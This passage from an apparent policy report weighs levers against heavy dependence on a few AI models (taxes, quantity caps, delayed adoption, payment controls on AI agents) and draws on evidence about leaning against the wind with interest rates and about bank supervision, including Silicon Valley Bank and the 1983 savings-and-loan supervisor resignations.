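| Average interval between joint failures | 50 years | 50 years | 167 years |
| Expected tasks stopped per quarter | 4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

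The tax makes a joint failure 10% smaller but no less likely. To bring the expected loss down to 1.2 tasks, it would have to cut AI use by 70%. The example overstates the tax's benefit by assuming that AI use falls as much for essential tasks as for trivial ones. The result also depends heavily on the 30% figure. If every fault that stopped the leading model also stopped the substitute, the rule would achieve nothing. The rule would also help less with the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found, and each firm would have to pay for a second contract and regular tests.

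Stein points out that Tinbergen's rule does not require each policy to have only one job, although people sometimes use it to argue that interest rates should be kept for inflation and supervision for financial stability. Both shower taps affect both the flow and the temperature, and the bather adjusts them together. Stein adds that central banks have more than one instrument, because they can change the mix of bonds they hold as well as the short-term interest rate. A government could likewise combine a tax with a rule on substitutes, but the instruments have to do different things. A token tax and a tax on computing both make nearly all AI more expensive, so having both would be little better than having one.

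### Prices and quantities

A tax sets a price and lets firms decide how much AI to use, while a cap sets the quantity and lets the price adjust. If the regulator knew exactly what each firm would lose by using less, the two could produce the same result. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares them when the regulator lacks that information.

Under a tax, no firm spends more on cutting its use than it would save in tax, but the regulator cannot be sure how much they will cut. A cap delivers a known cut at an unknown cost. Weitzman's approximation for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

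$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\,(C'')^2}\,\left(B'' + C''\right)$$

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about firms' costs. *C″* is how fast the cost of each further cut rises, and *B″*, a negative number, is how fast the benefit of each further cut falls. If the benefit of each further cut falls faster than its cost rises, Δ is negative and the regulator should set a quantity.

Suppose the staffing agency that all forty banks planned to call on can supply only ten. If a model fails, the harm is modest when ten or fewer banks depend on it and rises sharply beyond that. A regulator charges a fee for using the model, expecting thirty banks to drop it. Dropping it costs more than the regulator expected, so only fifteen do, and when the model fails, the remaining twenty-five overwhelm the agency. A limit of ten banks would have prevented this, though some banks might have paid a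 lot to comply. If each extra bank added the same small amount of harm, the fee would be better, because it would let a bank keep the model if dropping it were unusually expensive.

Correlated failures often have thresholds like this one, which favours quantity limits over taxes. But the regulator must also limit the right quantity. A national cap on all the computing used to run AI models would leave 80% of the work on the leading model, as the tax did. It could also make an outage worse, because rival suppliers would have fewer idle chips to serve the failed model's customers.

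### A model of slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman use a model to work out when a government should slow the spread of a promising technology. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology has disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back.

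A planner who cared about the whole of society would let sector *i* adopt the new technology only when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta_i-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output today, where *Q_N* and *Q_O* are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. It is the product of the current belief that the technology is dangerous (μ), the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is (λ), the chance that the sector cannot go back (η) and the value of what the sector would lose. That value includes the damage δ in sector *i*, added up over the future with a discount rate ρ and growth rates *g*.

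Waiting is valuable because society can learn more about the risk before committing to the technology. In the paper's numerical example, society starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is possible, in which case it would arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, that belief falls to about 8%, and adoption becomes worth the risk in sectors where it was too risky at the start. If half of the sectors cannot return to the old technology, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old, full adoption takes about 40 years.

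In the model, if the technology grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage, which makes being stuck with it worse. A short delay also sacrifices little when most of the gains lie far in the future. This result holds only for large damages. If the technology's output exceeds the harm it would do, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

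In the model, private firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore, would correct this completely. A uniform tax can delay adoption in every sector, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. For example, suppose a disaster at a games studio would do 2 units of damage, all borne by the studio, while a disaster at a hospital would do 5 units of damage, of which the hospital would bear only 1. Under any uniform tax, the hospital adopts before the studio, although the reverse order would be better for society. A uniform tax works perfectly only when the sectors that can do the most harm to society also have the most to lose themselves.

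Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest a policy for cases where sectors would adopt the technology in the wrong order: let low-damage sectors use it freely and make high-damage sectors wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this restriction is always better than no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage, and find that combining it with a uniform tax is better still. The government needs a rough idea of which sectors could do the most harm, but not details about each firm.

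The disasters in this model are misuses such as disinformation and AI-aided cyber attacks, so it does not describe dependence directly. The closest quantity is η, the chance that a sector cannot go back, which the model holds constant. In the model, a hospital that adopted AI last month is therefore as likely to be stuck as one whose staff last sorted referrals by hand ten years ago. In reality, η probably rises with use, and policy can lower it. The right side of the condition is proportional to η, so a rule that halved the chance of getting stuck would halve the expected loss and justify earlier adoption. For slow-building risks, working substitutes and practised staff could therefore partly replace delay as a safeguard.

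The case for delay also rests on the assumption that society learns about the danger just as fast when few sectors use the technology. But organisations learn much of what they know about outages and lost skills by using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this kind of learning could justify trials in a few sectors. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many scenarios, making firms liable after harm works better than restricting them in advance. Liability seems less promising for a joint failure, because a developer whose model stopped two hundred hospitals might not have the money to compensate them all.

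### What central bankers expect of interest rates

Interest rates already affect AI because companies borrow to build data centres. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor who chairs its Board's financial stability committee, said in July 2025 that a successful response to AI's disruption of jobs was vital but "lies outside the mandate of monetary policy" (Cook 2025, *AI*).

In February, Cook (2026) explained in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* why lower interest rates may not help workers replaced by AI. In an ordinary recession, people lose their jobs because customers spend too little, and lower rates encourage spending. If AI replaces workers while the economy is growing, more spending may raise prices without bringing their jobs back. Cook thought education and workforce policies might be better aimed at the problem. She also observed that investment in data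 centres and chips was soaring even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past 20 years, though perhaps it would have grown even more at lower rates. But if investors expect very large profits from AI, a rate high enough to deter them would first stop less profitable investments, such as a bakery's new oven.

In a speech at Stanford in May, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026) treated interest rates and AI's threats to financial stability separately. She based her view of interest rates on inflation and employment. The threats she discussed included correlated trading and the growing debt behind data centres, and she called for strong governance and risk management.

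AI can still move interest rates through inflation. CNA's *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* reports that in September 2026 Cook joined a unanimous vote to raise rates by a quarter of a point, with inflation at 3.4%. In October she named price pressure from the AI build-out as one of her main concerns for 2027. By contrast, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has argued in the past that AI could make the economy efficient enough to grow without more inflation, which might allow lower rates.

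If Warsh is right, the Fed would have reason to cut rates just as firms were adopting AI fastest. Data centres would become cheaper to finance while dependence on AI grew. A central bank that wanted to slow adoption would have to keep rates higher than inflation and employment required, and everyone with a loan would pay more interest.

### Controls on what AI agents can spend

Some levers act on one activity across many firms, so they are narrower than a tax on all AI and broader than an order to one company. One example would be requiring developers to hold larger reserves as their models become more capable. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, describes another, which uses the payment system. He works in payments at the Bank of England and wrote this on its staff blog, where employees give their own views rather than the Bank's.

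An AI agent can hire people, buy computing power or place advertisements only if it can pay. Most payments pass through a few banks, card networks and messaging systems, which by law must already watch for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Denton suggests that authorities could use the same channels to control agents. Owners might have to register any wallet that an agent controls. Payment companies could cap how much agents spend, restrict what they buy, flag unusual transactions and cut agents off in an emergency. Governments could relax these controls later if the fears proved exaggerated.

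Denton leaves open who should be in charge. A central bank might hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at stake, while a consumer regulator keeps the register. He also mentions a new authority for AI agents. An agent could avoid the controls by paying in cryptocurrency, but he expects most suppliers and workers to want ordinary money for some time, so authorities could watch the points where people exchange one for the other.

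These controls would miss much of the dependence on AI, because a model that sorts referrals or ranks loan applications never pays for anything. For agents that do make payments, the register could give supervisors information they lack. Denton does not propose making owners state which model each agent runs on, but if they had to, an authority could see how much spending depended on one model and set a tighter cap for it. The emergency cut-off would need more care. If most hospitals ordered supplies through agents built on the same model, blocking those agents all at once would cause the joint failure the authority was trying to prevent.

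## Interest rates as a defence against slow-building financial risk

Policy levers over AI are still proposals, so evidence of how a general lever performs against a slow-building risk has to come from other fields. Interest rates offer the longest record. A central bank can restrain a build-up of financial risk by setting rates higher than inflation and employment justify, which economists call "leaning against the wind". The alternative, known as "cleaning up", is to let the boom run and cut rates quickly after the crash.

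### Lean or clean

*Leaning Against the Wind and Crisis Risk* (Schularick, Ter Steege and Ward, 2020) contrasts the two largest financial crises of the past century. Between January 1928 and August 1929, the US Federal Reserve raised its rate from 3.5% to 6% because it was worried about speculation in shares and commercial property. Most economic historians now think the rises helped to cause the Great Depression. In the 2000s, the Fed set rates to manage inflation and employment rather than to restrain the boom in housing and credit, which ended in the crisis of 2008.

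Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, was the best-known defender of cleaning up after bubbles. He argued that a central bank cannot be sure a boom is a bubble until it bursts. He also thought a small rate rise would not stop a bubble, and one large enough to stop it would hurt the rest of the economy. Events seemed to support him after technology shares collapsed in 2000. The Fed cut its rate from 6.5% to 1% by mid-2003, and the recession was mild.

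Around the same time, Ben Bernanke and Mark Gertler simulated an economy under different policies and similarly concluded that a central bank should respond to share and house prices only as far as those prices change the outlook for inflation. Bernanke also feared that trying to prick a bubble could cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

Claudio Borio, Philip Lowe and William White worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They argued that low inflation did not mean the economy was safe. Debt and asset prices can rise together for years while consumer prices hardly move, and they thought such a joint rise gave usable warning of a crisis. White added that if central banks cut rates after every crash but never raise them to restrain a boom, each round of cuts leaves the economy with more debt when the next crash comes.

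In October 2008, Greenspan told Congress that he had been wrong to trust lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders. He was conceding a point about supervision, and he continued to deny that the Fed's interest rate had caused the housing boom. Bernanke, his successor, wanted stronger regulation as the main defence but no longer ruled out using interest rates where regulation fell short. By 2013 he was warning that a long period of low rates could undermine financial stability. The BIS economists felt that the crisis had proved them right, and the BIS's annual reports pressed harder for raising interest rates to restrain financial booms.

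Richter, Schularick and Wachtel (2021, *When to Lean against the Wind*) studied 17 countries over nearly 150 years and found that policymakers can tell good credit booms from bad ones fairly accurately as they happen. The bad ones tend to come with rising house prices and with banks lending more relative to their deposits. Greenspan's claim that nobody can identify a dangerous boom in time therefore looks too strong, but a central bank that identifies one still has to decide whether a higher interest rate would help.

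### Svensson's calculation

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (Svensson, 2016), published in a journal in 2017, is the most influential attempt to quantify that decision. Lars Svensson sat on the board of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, from 2007 to 2013 and opposed the bank's own attempt at leaning. His 2016 slides listed the BIS as a strong promoter of leaning and Bernanke, Janet Yellen, Mario Draghi and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) among the sceptics.

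He asks what happens if a central bank holds its rate one percentage point higher for a year and then lets it return to normal. His main inputs are these:

1. Unemployment rises by about half a percentage point after a year and a half, then slowly falls back. This comes from the Riksbank's main economic model.
2. Household debt, adjusted for inflation, falls by about 1% within two years and is back on its old path after about eight. This is also a Riksbank estimate, and it is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or even a rise.
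3. A crisis starts with a probability of 3.2% a year, or once in 31 years on average, and slower growth in debt makes one less likely. Svensson takes the size of this effect from a study of 14 countries between 1870 and 2008.
4. A crisis lasts eight quarters and adds five percentage points to unemployment.

A 3.2% chance per year of a crisis starting is 0.8% per quarter. Since a crisis lasts eight quarters, the chance of being in one at any time is about 8 × 0.8%, or 6.4%. The higher interest rate lowers this by at most 0.23 percentage points, in the eighteenth quarter. In that quarter, the rate rise still adds 0.16 points to unemployment, while the lower chance of a crisis reduces expected unemployment by only 5 × 0.0023, or about 0.01 points.

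After about six years the benefit reverses and a crisis becomes slightly more likely, because debt is climbing back to its old path and so grows faster than it would have without the rate rise. Over ten years the two effects roughly cancel out, so the central bank has delayed some of the risk without reducing the total.

Comparing averages may be unfair to leaning, because most people would accept slightly higher unemployment to avoid a disaster. Svensson therefore squares the gap between actual unemployment and its desirable level, so that a gap of five points counts as 25 times as bad as a gap of one. If *u* is the gap without a crisis and *p* is the chance of being in a crisis, the expected loss is

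$$L = (1-p)\,u^2 + p\,(u+5)^2$$

This formula includes the cost that Svensson says earlier studies overlooked. Suppose leaning has left unemployment half a point too high. If no crisis comes, the loss is 0.5², or 0.25. If a crisis does come, unemployment is 5.5 points too high instead of 5, and the loss is 30.25 instead of 25. The extra half point adds 5.25 to the loss in a crisis, 21 times what it adds without one, and leaning cannot rule out a crisis before unemployment has come back down.

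If unemployment starts at its desirable level, the effect of a slightly higher interest rate in any one quarter is

$$\text{cost} = 2 \times 5p \times (\text{rise in unemployment}), \qquad \text{benefit} = 25 \times (\text{fall in } p)$$

The benefit is largest in the eighteenth quarter, when it is 25 × 0.0023, or 0.058. The cost in that quarter is 2 × 5 × 0.064 × 0.16, or 0.102. The table shows the same calculation with one input changed at a time.

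| Changed input | Cost in quarter 18 | Benefit in quarter 18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.102 | 0.058 |
| The rate rise adds half as much to unemployment | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| The rate rise cuts the chance of a crisis by twice as much | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Unemployment is already 0.25 points too high | 0.182 | 0.063 |
| A crisis is equally costly however weak the economy is | 0 | 0.058 |

Some of these changes make leaning look worthwhile in its best quarter. Over the full ten years, though, the costs add up to 3.71, while the benefits are about zero because the chance of a crisis falls and then rises again. Halving the effect on unemployment would still leave a cost of about 1.86 and almost no benefit.

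Svensson also considers the case without this reversal, in which debt stays 1% lower forever. The benefits then add up to 0.64, still less than a fifth of the 3.71 in costs. Avoiding a crisis saves 25 in each of eight quarters, or 200 in total. To justify its costs, the rate rise would therefore have to lower the chance of a crisis over the decade by 3.71 ÷ 200, or about 1.9 percentage points. With permanently lower debt, it lowers that chance by about 0.3 points.

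### What the critics dispute

Gourio, Kashyap and Sim built a model economy in which excess credit raises the risk of a crisis. They compared a central bank that responds to excess credit, a policy known as leaning, with one that responds to how far output is from its normal level. They found that leaning may be attractive, depending on the severity of crises and other factors. Andrew Filardo and Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the BIS concluded that leaning was the better policy.

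Svensson (2017), in *Leaning Against the Wind*, traces such results to the assumption in the last row of the table. If a crisis does the same damage however weak the economy was beforehand, a little leaning does almost no harm and is worth doing. But by Svensson's account, the best policy in Gourio and colleagues' model lowers the chance of a crisis only from 2.08% to 2.02% a year, or from one every 48.1 years to one every 49.5. The benefit is equivalent to raising everyone's consumption by less than 0.1%.

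Svensson's own assumption seems more realistic, since people who lost their jobs because of leaning are still out of work when the crisis arrives. But he also assumes that a crisis adds the same five percentage points to unemployment whether or not the central bank has leaned. A central bank that enters a crisis with a higher rate has more room to cut it, which could matter a great deal if rates would otherwise be near zero. His main calculation leaves out this benefit of leaning.

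The BIS objected that Svensson had tested a single temporary rise in interest rates. It wants central banks to lean steadily through the whole financial cycle, so that lenders come to expect it and behave more cautiously. Svensson replies that a good steady policy should also do some good when tried for a year, which is not very convincing if the policy is supposed to work by changing expectations. His better answer is that lenders would not believe in a new policy at first, so for several years they would experience it as a series of unexpected rises.

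Critics have also questioned Svensson's estimates. He replies that the effects of interest rates on crises would have to be more than 5 to 40 standard errors larger than his main estimates to overturn the result. But a standard error measures only the uncertainty from limited data, not the possibility that the method measures the wrong thing. Svensson's main calculation assumes that interest rates affect the chance of a crisis only through debt growth, but they could also act through asset prices or the cost of repaying existing loans.

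Svensson finds that weak supervision strengthens the case against using interest rates to contain financial risk, although many people see them as a fallback for when supervisors fail. He supposes that weak supervision lets debt grow faster, which raises the chance of a crisis from 3.2% to 4.2% a year. Raising rates to slow that growth then does more harm, because the economy is more likely to be in a crisis while the higher rates are raising unemployment. The benefit also increases, but from a smaller base, so the harm exceeds it by a wider margin.

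Svensson's crisis estimates do not fully answer Stein's argument that interest rates reach lenders whom supervisors cannot, because the historical study behind them counts only bank loans. If higher rates mainly restrained hedge funds and other non-bank lenders, much of the benefit would not show up in his figures. Nobody in this exchange measured the size of that missing benefit.

### Sweden after 2010

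The Riksbank raised its policy rate from 0.25% in July 2010 to 2% in July 2011, while Svensson, a member of its board, argued for lower rates. Inflation, excluding the direct effect of mortgage rates, was about 1% in 2012 and about 0.5% in 2014, well below the 2% target. Unemployment stayed close to 8%, and household debt remained at roughly 170% of disposable income. The Riksbank began cutting its rate in December 2011. The rate reached zero by October 2014 and fell below zero a few months later.

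The Riksbank's own estimates suggest it should have expected little effect on debt. If a one-point rise lowers debt by 1%, a rise of 1.75 points would take a household's debt from 170% of its income to about 167%. The same rise would add almost 0.9 points to unemployment. These figures are rough, because the estimates describe a rise that lasts one year and the actual one was gradual. The ratio of debt to income might not have fallen at all, since higher interest rates also slow the growth of prices and incomes. Svensson cites several studies in which a higher rate pushed up the ratio of debt to national income.

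The Riksbank's defenders say its first rate rises were not really an attempt to curb financial risk. Sweden's economy grew by about 6% in 2010, forecasters expected inflation to pick up, and few people foresaw how badly the euro area's debt crisis would hurt Swedish exports. They point out that inflation fell across much of Europe, including in countries that had not raised rates to curb financial risk, and that Swedish debt might have grown faster with lower rates.

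Their defence works better for 2010 than for 2012 and 2013, when inflation was already low and the Riksbank gave household debt as a reason not to cut faster. By 2013, Svensson notes, the bank was explicitly justifying higher rates as a way to make a future crisis less likely or less severe. Sweden is only one country, and nobody can observe what would have happened there with lower rates, so a longer record from many countries is more informative.

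### Raising rates during a boom

Simply comparing booms with and without rate rises would be misleading, because central banks may raise rates in the most dangerous booms, and the rises would then look harmful even if they helped. Schularick and colleagues avoid this problem by studying countries that fix their exchange rate to another country's currency. If money can move freely across borders, such a country has to follow the other country's interest rate, or investors will move their money to wherever it earns more and the fixed exchange rate will collapse. Its rates may therefore rise for reasons unrelated to its own boom.

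Schularick and colleagues also use a Swedish example, which they present as a rate rise during a boom. In December 1991, Germany's central bank raised rates to fight inflation after reunification, and the Riksbank had to follow to defend the krona. The example is not ideal, because some large Swedish banks were already in trouble by the autumn of 1991.

The data cover 17 countries since 1870 and include 171 credit booms in countries with fixed exchange rates. In 98 of these booms, the country to whose currency the exchange rate was fixed raised its interest rate. A rise of one percentage point during a boom increased the risk of a financial crisis by about 10 percentage points over the following year. The risk stayed high for about two years, and in five years it never fell below what it would have been without the rate rise.

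Leaning didn't make the crises milder either. Five years after a crisis began, output was about 8% below trend whether or not rates had gone up beforehand. This is less favourable to leaning than Svensson's result, since he allows it some temporary benefit. In the version published in 2021, Schularick and colleagues still conclude that raising rates during a boom is more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one.

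The study measures the effects of unexpected rate rises, so it does not test the steady, predictable leaning that the BIS recommends. A rate rise in Germany or the United States may also harm a smaller country in other ways, such as by reducing demand for its exports. Schularick and colleagues checked for such effects and found similar results, but no test can rule them out completely.

### Keeping rates low for years

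Grimm, Jordà and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Monetary Policy and Financial Instability*, ask instead whether years of low rates make a later crisis more likely. They use about 2,500 country-years of data from 18 countries between 1870 and 2020, excluding the world wars.

They do not simply look at whether rates were low, because a rate of 2% might be low in one decade and high in another. They compare the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation, with the natural rate, the real rate at which the economy would have full employment and stable inflation. Policy is loose when the real rate is below the natural rate. They average this gap over five years:

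$$\text{stance}_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\left(r_{t-k} - r^*_{t-k}\right)$$

Here *r* is the real rate and *r\** is the natural rate. The chance that a financial crisis starts in a typical three-year period is 10.5%. If policy has averaged one percentage point looser for five years, that chance is 2.2 percentage points higher five to seven years later and 3.2 points higher seven to nine years later. When Grimm and colleagues use surprise rate changes from abroad, much as Schularick and colleagues do, the five-to-seven-year estimate rises to 5.8 points. Further ahead, the chance of a crisis more than doubles, to over 20%.

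Loose policy seems to raise the risk of a crisis by feeding booms in credit and asset prices. In the 2000s, for example, the European Central Bank's single interest rate for the euro area suited slow-growing countries such as Germany and France but was too low for Spain and Ireland, where credit and house prices rose much faster. The level of the real rate alone does not predict crises. Rates were very low in the 2010s, but the natural rate had fallen too, so policy in many countries was not exceptionally loose relative to it.

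Nobody can observe the natural rate directly. Grimm and colleagues estimate it from inflation and from short-term and long-term interest rates, using data up to 2020, so their estimates for the 1920s or the 2000s draw on data that central bankers at the time did not have. Their results hold, though less precisely, when the rate is estimated another way. But a central bank acting on their findings would have to guess the natural rate as events unfolded.

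### Why both findings can be true

Low interest rates lead to crises by encouraging people to borrow more, and raising rates later also leads to crises by making existing debts harder to repay. Suppose a family borrows £300,000 at a variable rate of 2% and pays £6,000 a year in interest. If the rate had been 4% from the start, £6,000 would have covered the interest on only £150,000, and the family would probably have borrowed less. But once it has borrowed £300,000, raising the rate to 5% increases the interest to £15,000 a year on the same loan, and the family may default.

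Grimm and colleagues similarly interpret the history as showing that years of loose policy build up risk, and that a sudden rise in rates can then set off a crisis. They describe a related study by Jiménez and colleagues, also from 2026, which finds that crises often follow when rates jump after a period of low rates and rising asset prices. A general lever can therefore help create a risk and still be a poor tool for removing it once it has built up.

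Raising rates earlier might work better. Grimm and colleagues find that very tight policy lowers the later risk of a crisis by about as much as very loose policy raises it. Svensson invites others to redo his calculation with new estimates, and those from Grimm and colleagues change the result considerably. Raising rates by one percentage point for one year raises their five-year average by 0.2 points. On the larger of the new estimates, this would lower the chance of a crisis by 0.2 × 5.8, or about 1.2 percentage points, five to seven years later, and by about 2 points further ahead. The later reduction would meet the 1.9 points needed for the benefits of leaning to match its harms.

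This conversion is crude because it assumes that one year of tight policy does a fifth as much good as five. It also relies on the most favourable estimates, which are very uncertain. With the smaller estimates, the fall is only about 0.4 to 0.6 points in each three-year period, and leaning probably still does more harm than good. But the larger estimates show that Svensson's conclusion is less secure than his standard errors suggest, at least for leaning that begins before a boom.

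Starting early is difficult in practice. Schularick and colleagues tested rate rises in the early part of a boom, in one version only its first year, and found that even these tended to trigger crises. A central bank might therefore have to keep rates higher before credit starts to boom, and before the warning signs that Richter and colleagues identified appear. It would be asking people to accept higher unemployment now to prevent a crisis that might otherwise happen seven years later.

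Grimm and colleagues point out that the long delay between loose policy and a crisis gives authorities time to use other tools, including limits on lending. They could not test how well these limits work because governments did not have them for most of the past 150 years. *Leaning Against the Wind*, by Brandao-Marques, Gelos and colleagues, compared the tools by estimating how each one changes the range of possible outcomes for growth and inflation, including the worst ones. It found that when loose financial conditions threatened future growth, tightening system-wide rules on lenders had a net benefit, but raising interest rates did more harm than good.

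## What financial supervisors caught and what they missed

Bank supervisors can fail by missing a risk, by noticing it but acting too late, or by dealing properly with each bank while the total risk across banks keeps growing. Better staff or firmer habits could fix the first two failures, but the third requires an authority that tracks risk across all banks. The evidence on all three comes mainly from American and British banking.

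### How supervisors examine a bank

The Fed sorts banks by size and applies stricter rules and more staff to the larger ones. Its account of its own methods, in a review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, describes a sequence that most bank supervisors would recognise:

1. **Monitoring.** Throughout the year, staff meet the bank's managers, read its internal risk reports and talk to other supervisors.
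2. **Examination.** A team studies one subject in depth, such as how the bank would raise cash if depositors left.
3. **Findings.** The team writes down problems that the bank must fix. The Fed calls these "matters requiring attention", or "immediate attention" if they are urgent.
4. **Ratings.** Supervisors grade the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market prices from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient).
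5. **Enforcement.** If the bank is in poor shape, supervisors can negotiate an informal agreement with it and, beyond that, issue formal orders.

Supervisors judge how well managers run a bank but do not run it themselves. Each step of the supervisory process gives the bank time to respond, which protects it from arbitrary orders but slows supervision.

The Fed also runs "horizontal" examinations of large banks, in which staff ask several banks the same questions and compare their risks and practices. These examinations would also be a natural way to discover that forty banks rely on one AI model, provided someone adds up the answers.

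### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money they had raised from investors, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, for example, loses about a fifth of its value when new bonds pay 4%.

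On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to go the day after, together about 85% of all deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

Supervisors missed some of the danger. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, published that April, they rated SVB's access to cash "strong" while the bank was growing fastest. One reason was that they used a standard measure of stable funding, the ratio of core deposits to assets, which made the bank look safe because it did not count large, uninsured accounts as a weakness. The bank had also broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, but supervisors still rated this risk satisfactory and did not treat it as important until late 2022. The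 hours they scheduled for the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020.

They noticed other problems and moved slowly. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on the bank's access to cash; considered a poor rating for governance but decided they lacked support for it |
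| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest rate risk |
| December 2022 | Warned senior Fed officials that access to cash was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
| February 2023 | Named the bank to the Fed's Board as an example of significant risk |
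| March 2023 | Were still drafting an informal enforcement agreement, after more than seven months, when the bank failed |

The Federal Reserve gives several reasons for the delay. A different team had rated the bank satisfactory in July 2021, and staff were reluctant to overturn such a recent rating. Staff also told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them, although this was not a written policy. Finally, regional supervisors usually sought the agreement of the Board's staff in Washington, who also graded their performance.

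A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the Fed had the wrong diagnosis, because supervisors had been quite assertive, but about processes rather than the risks that brought the bank down. The Fed's list of open findings partly supports him. About a dozen of the 31 concern computer systems, access rights or data, and only one concerns interest rate risk. One urgent finding, on "vulnerability remediation", had been open since June 2020. But the six findings on access to cash, open for 16 months, were about what later went wrong.

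The two accounts call for different remedies. If supervisors were too timid, they need backing to act on thinner evidence. If they were distracted, they need a shorter list of concerns, because boldness alone would lead them to issue more findings on matters such as passwords. The Fed's review was not neutral on this question. Michael Barr, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, led the review (Federal Reserve, 2023), and it put part of the blame on policies adopted before he took office.

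Another remedy would give supervisors less discretion. American law already requires them to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels, but SVB's reported capital looked healthy. The GAO, Congress's auditor, has examined triggers based on unsafe practices instead of capital. Such a trigger might require an enforcement order if a bank left an urgent finding open for a year, but it would not help with a risk that nobody had written up.

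A single failure is weak evidence of how well supervision works, because successes are hard to see. If supervisors persuade a bank to reduce its risk and it survives, nobody publishes a review, and most of the correspondence is confidential. A better test is to see what happens when some banks lose their supervisors, as once happened unintentionally because of an American government decision.

### The lenders whose supervisors resigned

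In the early 1980s, savings and loan associations held about a quarter of the assets of American deposit-taking institutions, mostly as home loans. Twelve regional offices supervised them. In September 1983, the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. That left only two field supervisors for almost 500 lenders across 550,000 square miles.

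Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment. Its official purpose was better transport links, not anything the lenders had done. The rules also stayed the same, so any change in behaviour should reflect the loss of supervision rather than of regulation. For federally chartered lenders, they compare the change in this district with the change in others:

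$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{affected district}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{other districts}}$$

The comparison works if both groups would have changed equally without the move. Their holdings of risky property investments did change in parallel in the year before the move.

After the supervisors left, lenders in the affected district moved an extra 3.5 to 5% of their assets into commercial property, construction loans and similar investments. The gap between them and other lenders exceeded 7 percentage points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21% more than other lenders. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other lenders.

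Shifts of this size could make a lender insolvent, because the average lender's tangible capital (which excludes intangible assets such as goodwill) was less than 1% of its assets. If such a lender put an extra 5% of its assets into construction loans and lost a fifth of that money, it would lose all its tangible capital.

In early 1986, the other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners to the region for six weeks. They issued many enforcement orders, and the additional risk-taking stopped.

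Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the chance of failure by about 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26% in other districts. That amounts to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, by a calculation they call naive. Failures in the district were also more expensive, partly because insolvent lenders stayed open longer. The lack of supervisors therefore led lenders to take more risk and delayed the closure of insolvent ones.

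The obvious alternative explanation is the oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana. Kandrac and Schlusche find similar results when they leave out Texas, and again when they compare only Arkansas with Missouri, two neighbouring states with little oil. Commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, showed no comparable shift. But all the affected lenders were in one district, so something else specific to its savings and loans could have contributed. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reports the same pattern.

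The staff who left were mostly supervisors, who could question the quality of a loan or a manager's competence. Separate examiners, employed by the government, checked the books against the rules. Fewer of them left at first, although examinations also fell by 28%. This suggests that compliance checks were a poor substitute for people with the authority to use their judgement.

The experiment tests something close to removing supervision, so it cannot show what a few more supervisors would achieve at a bank that already has many. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) is more directly relevant. It compares the largest banks in each Fed district, which receive more supervisory attention, with similar banks that rank lower because their districts have bigger banks. The top-ranked banks hold safer loans and suffer less in downturns, without lower growth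 or profits. By contrast, Kandrac and Schlusche cite a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues that found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient they were.

### A capital buffer for credit booms

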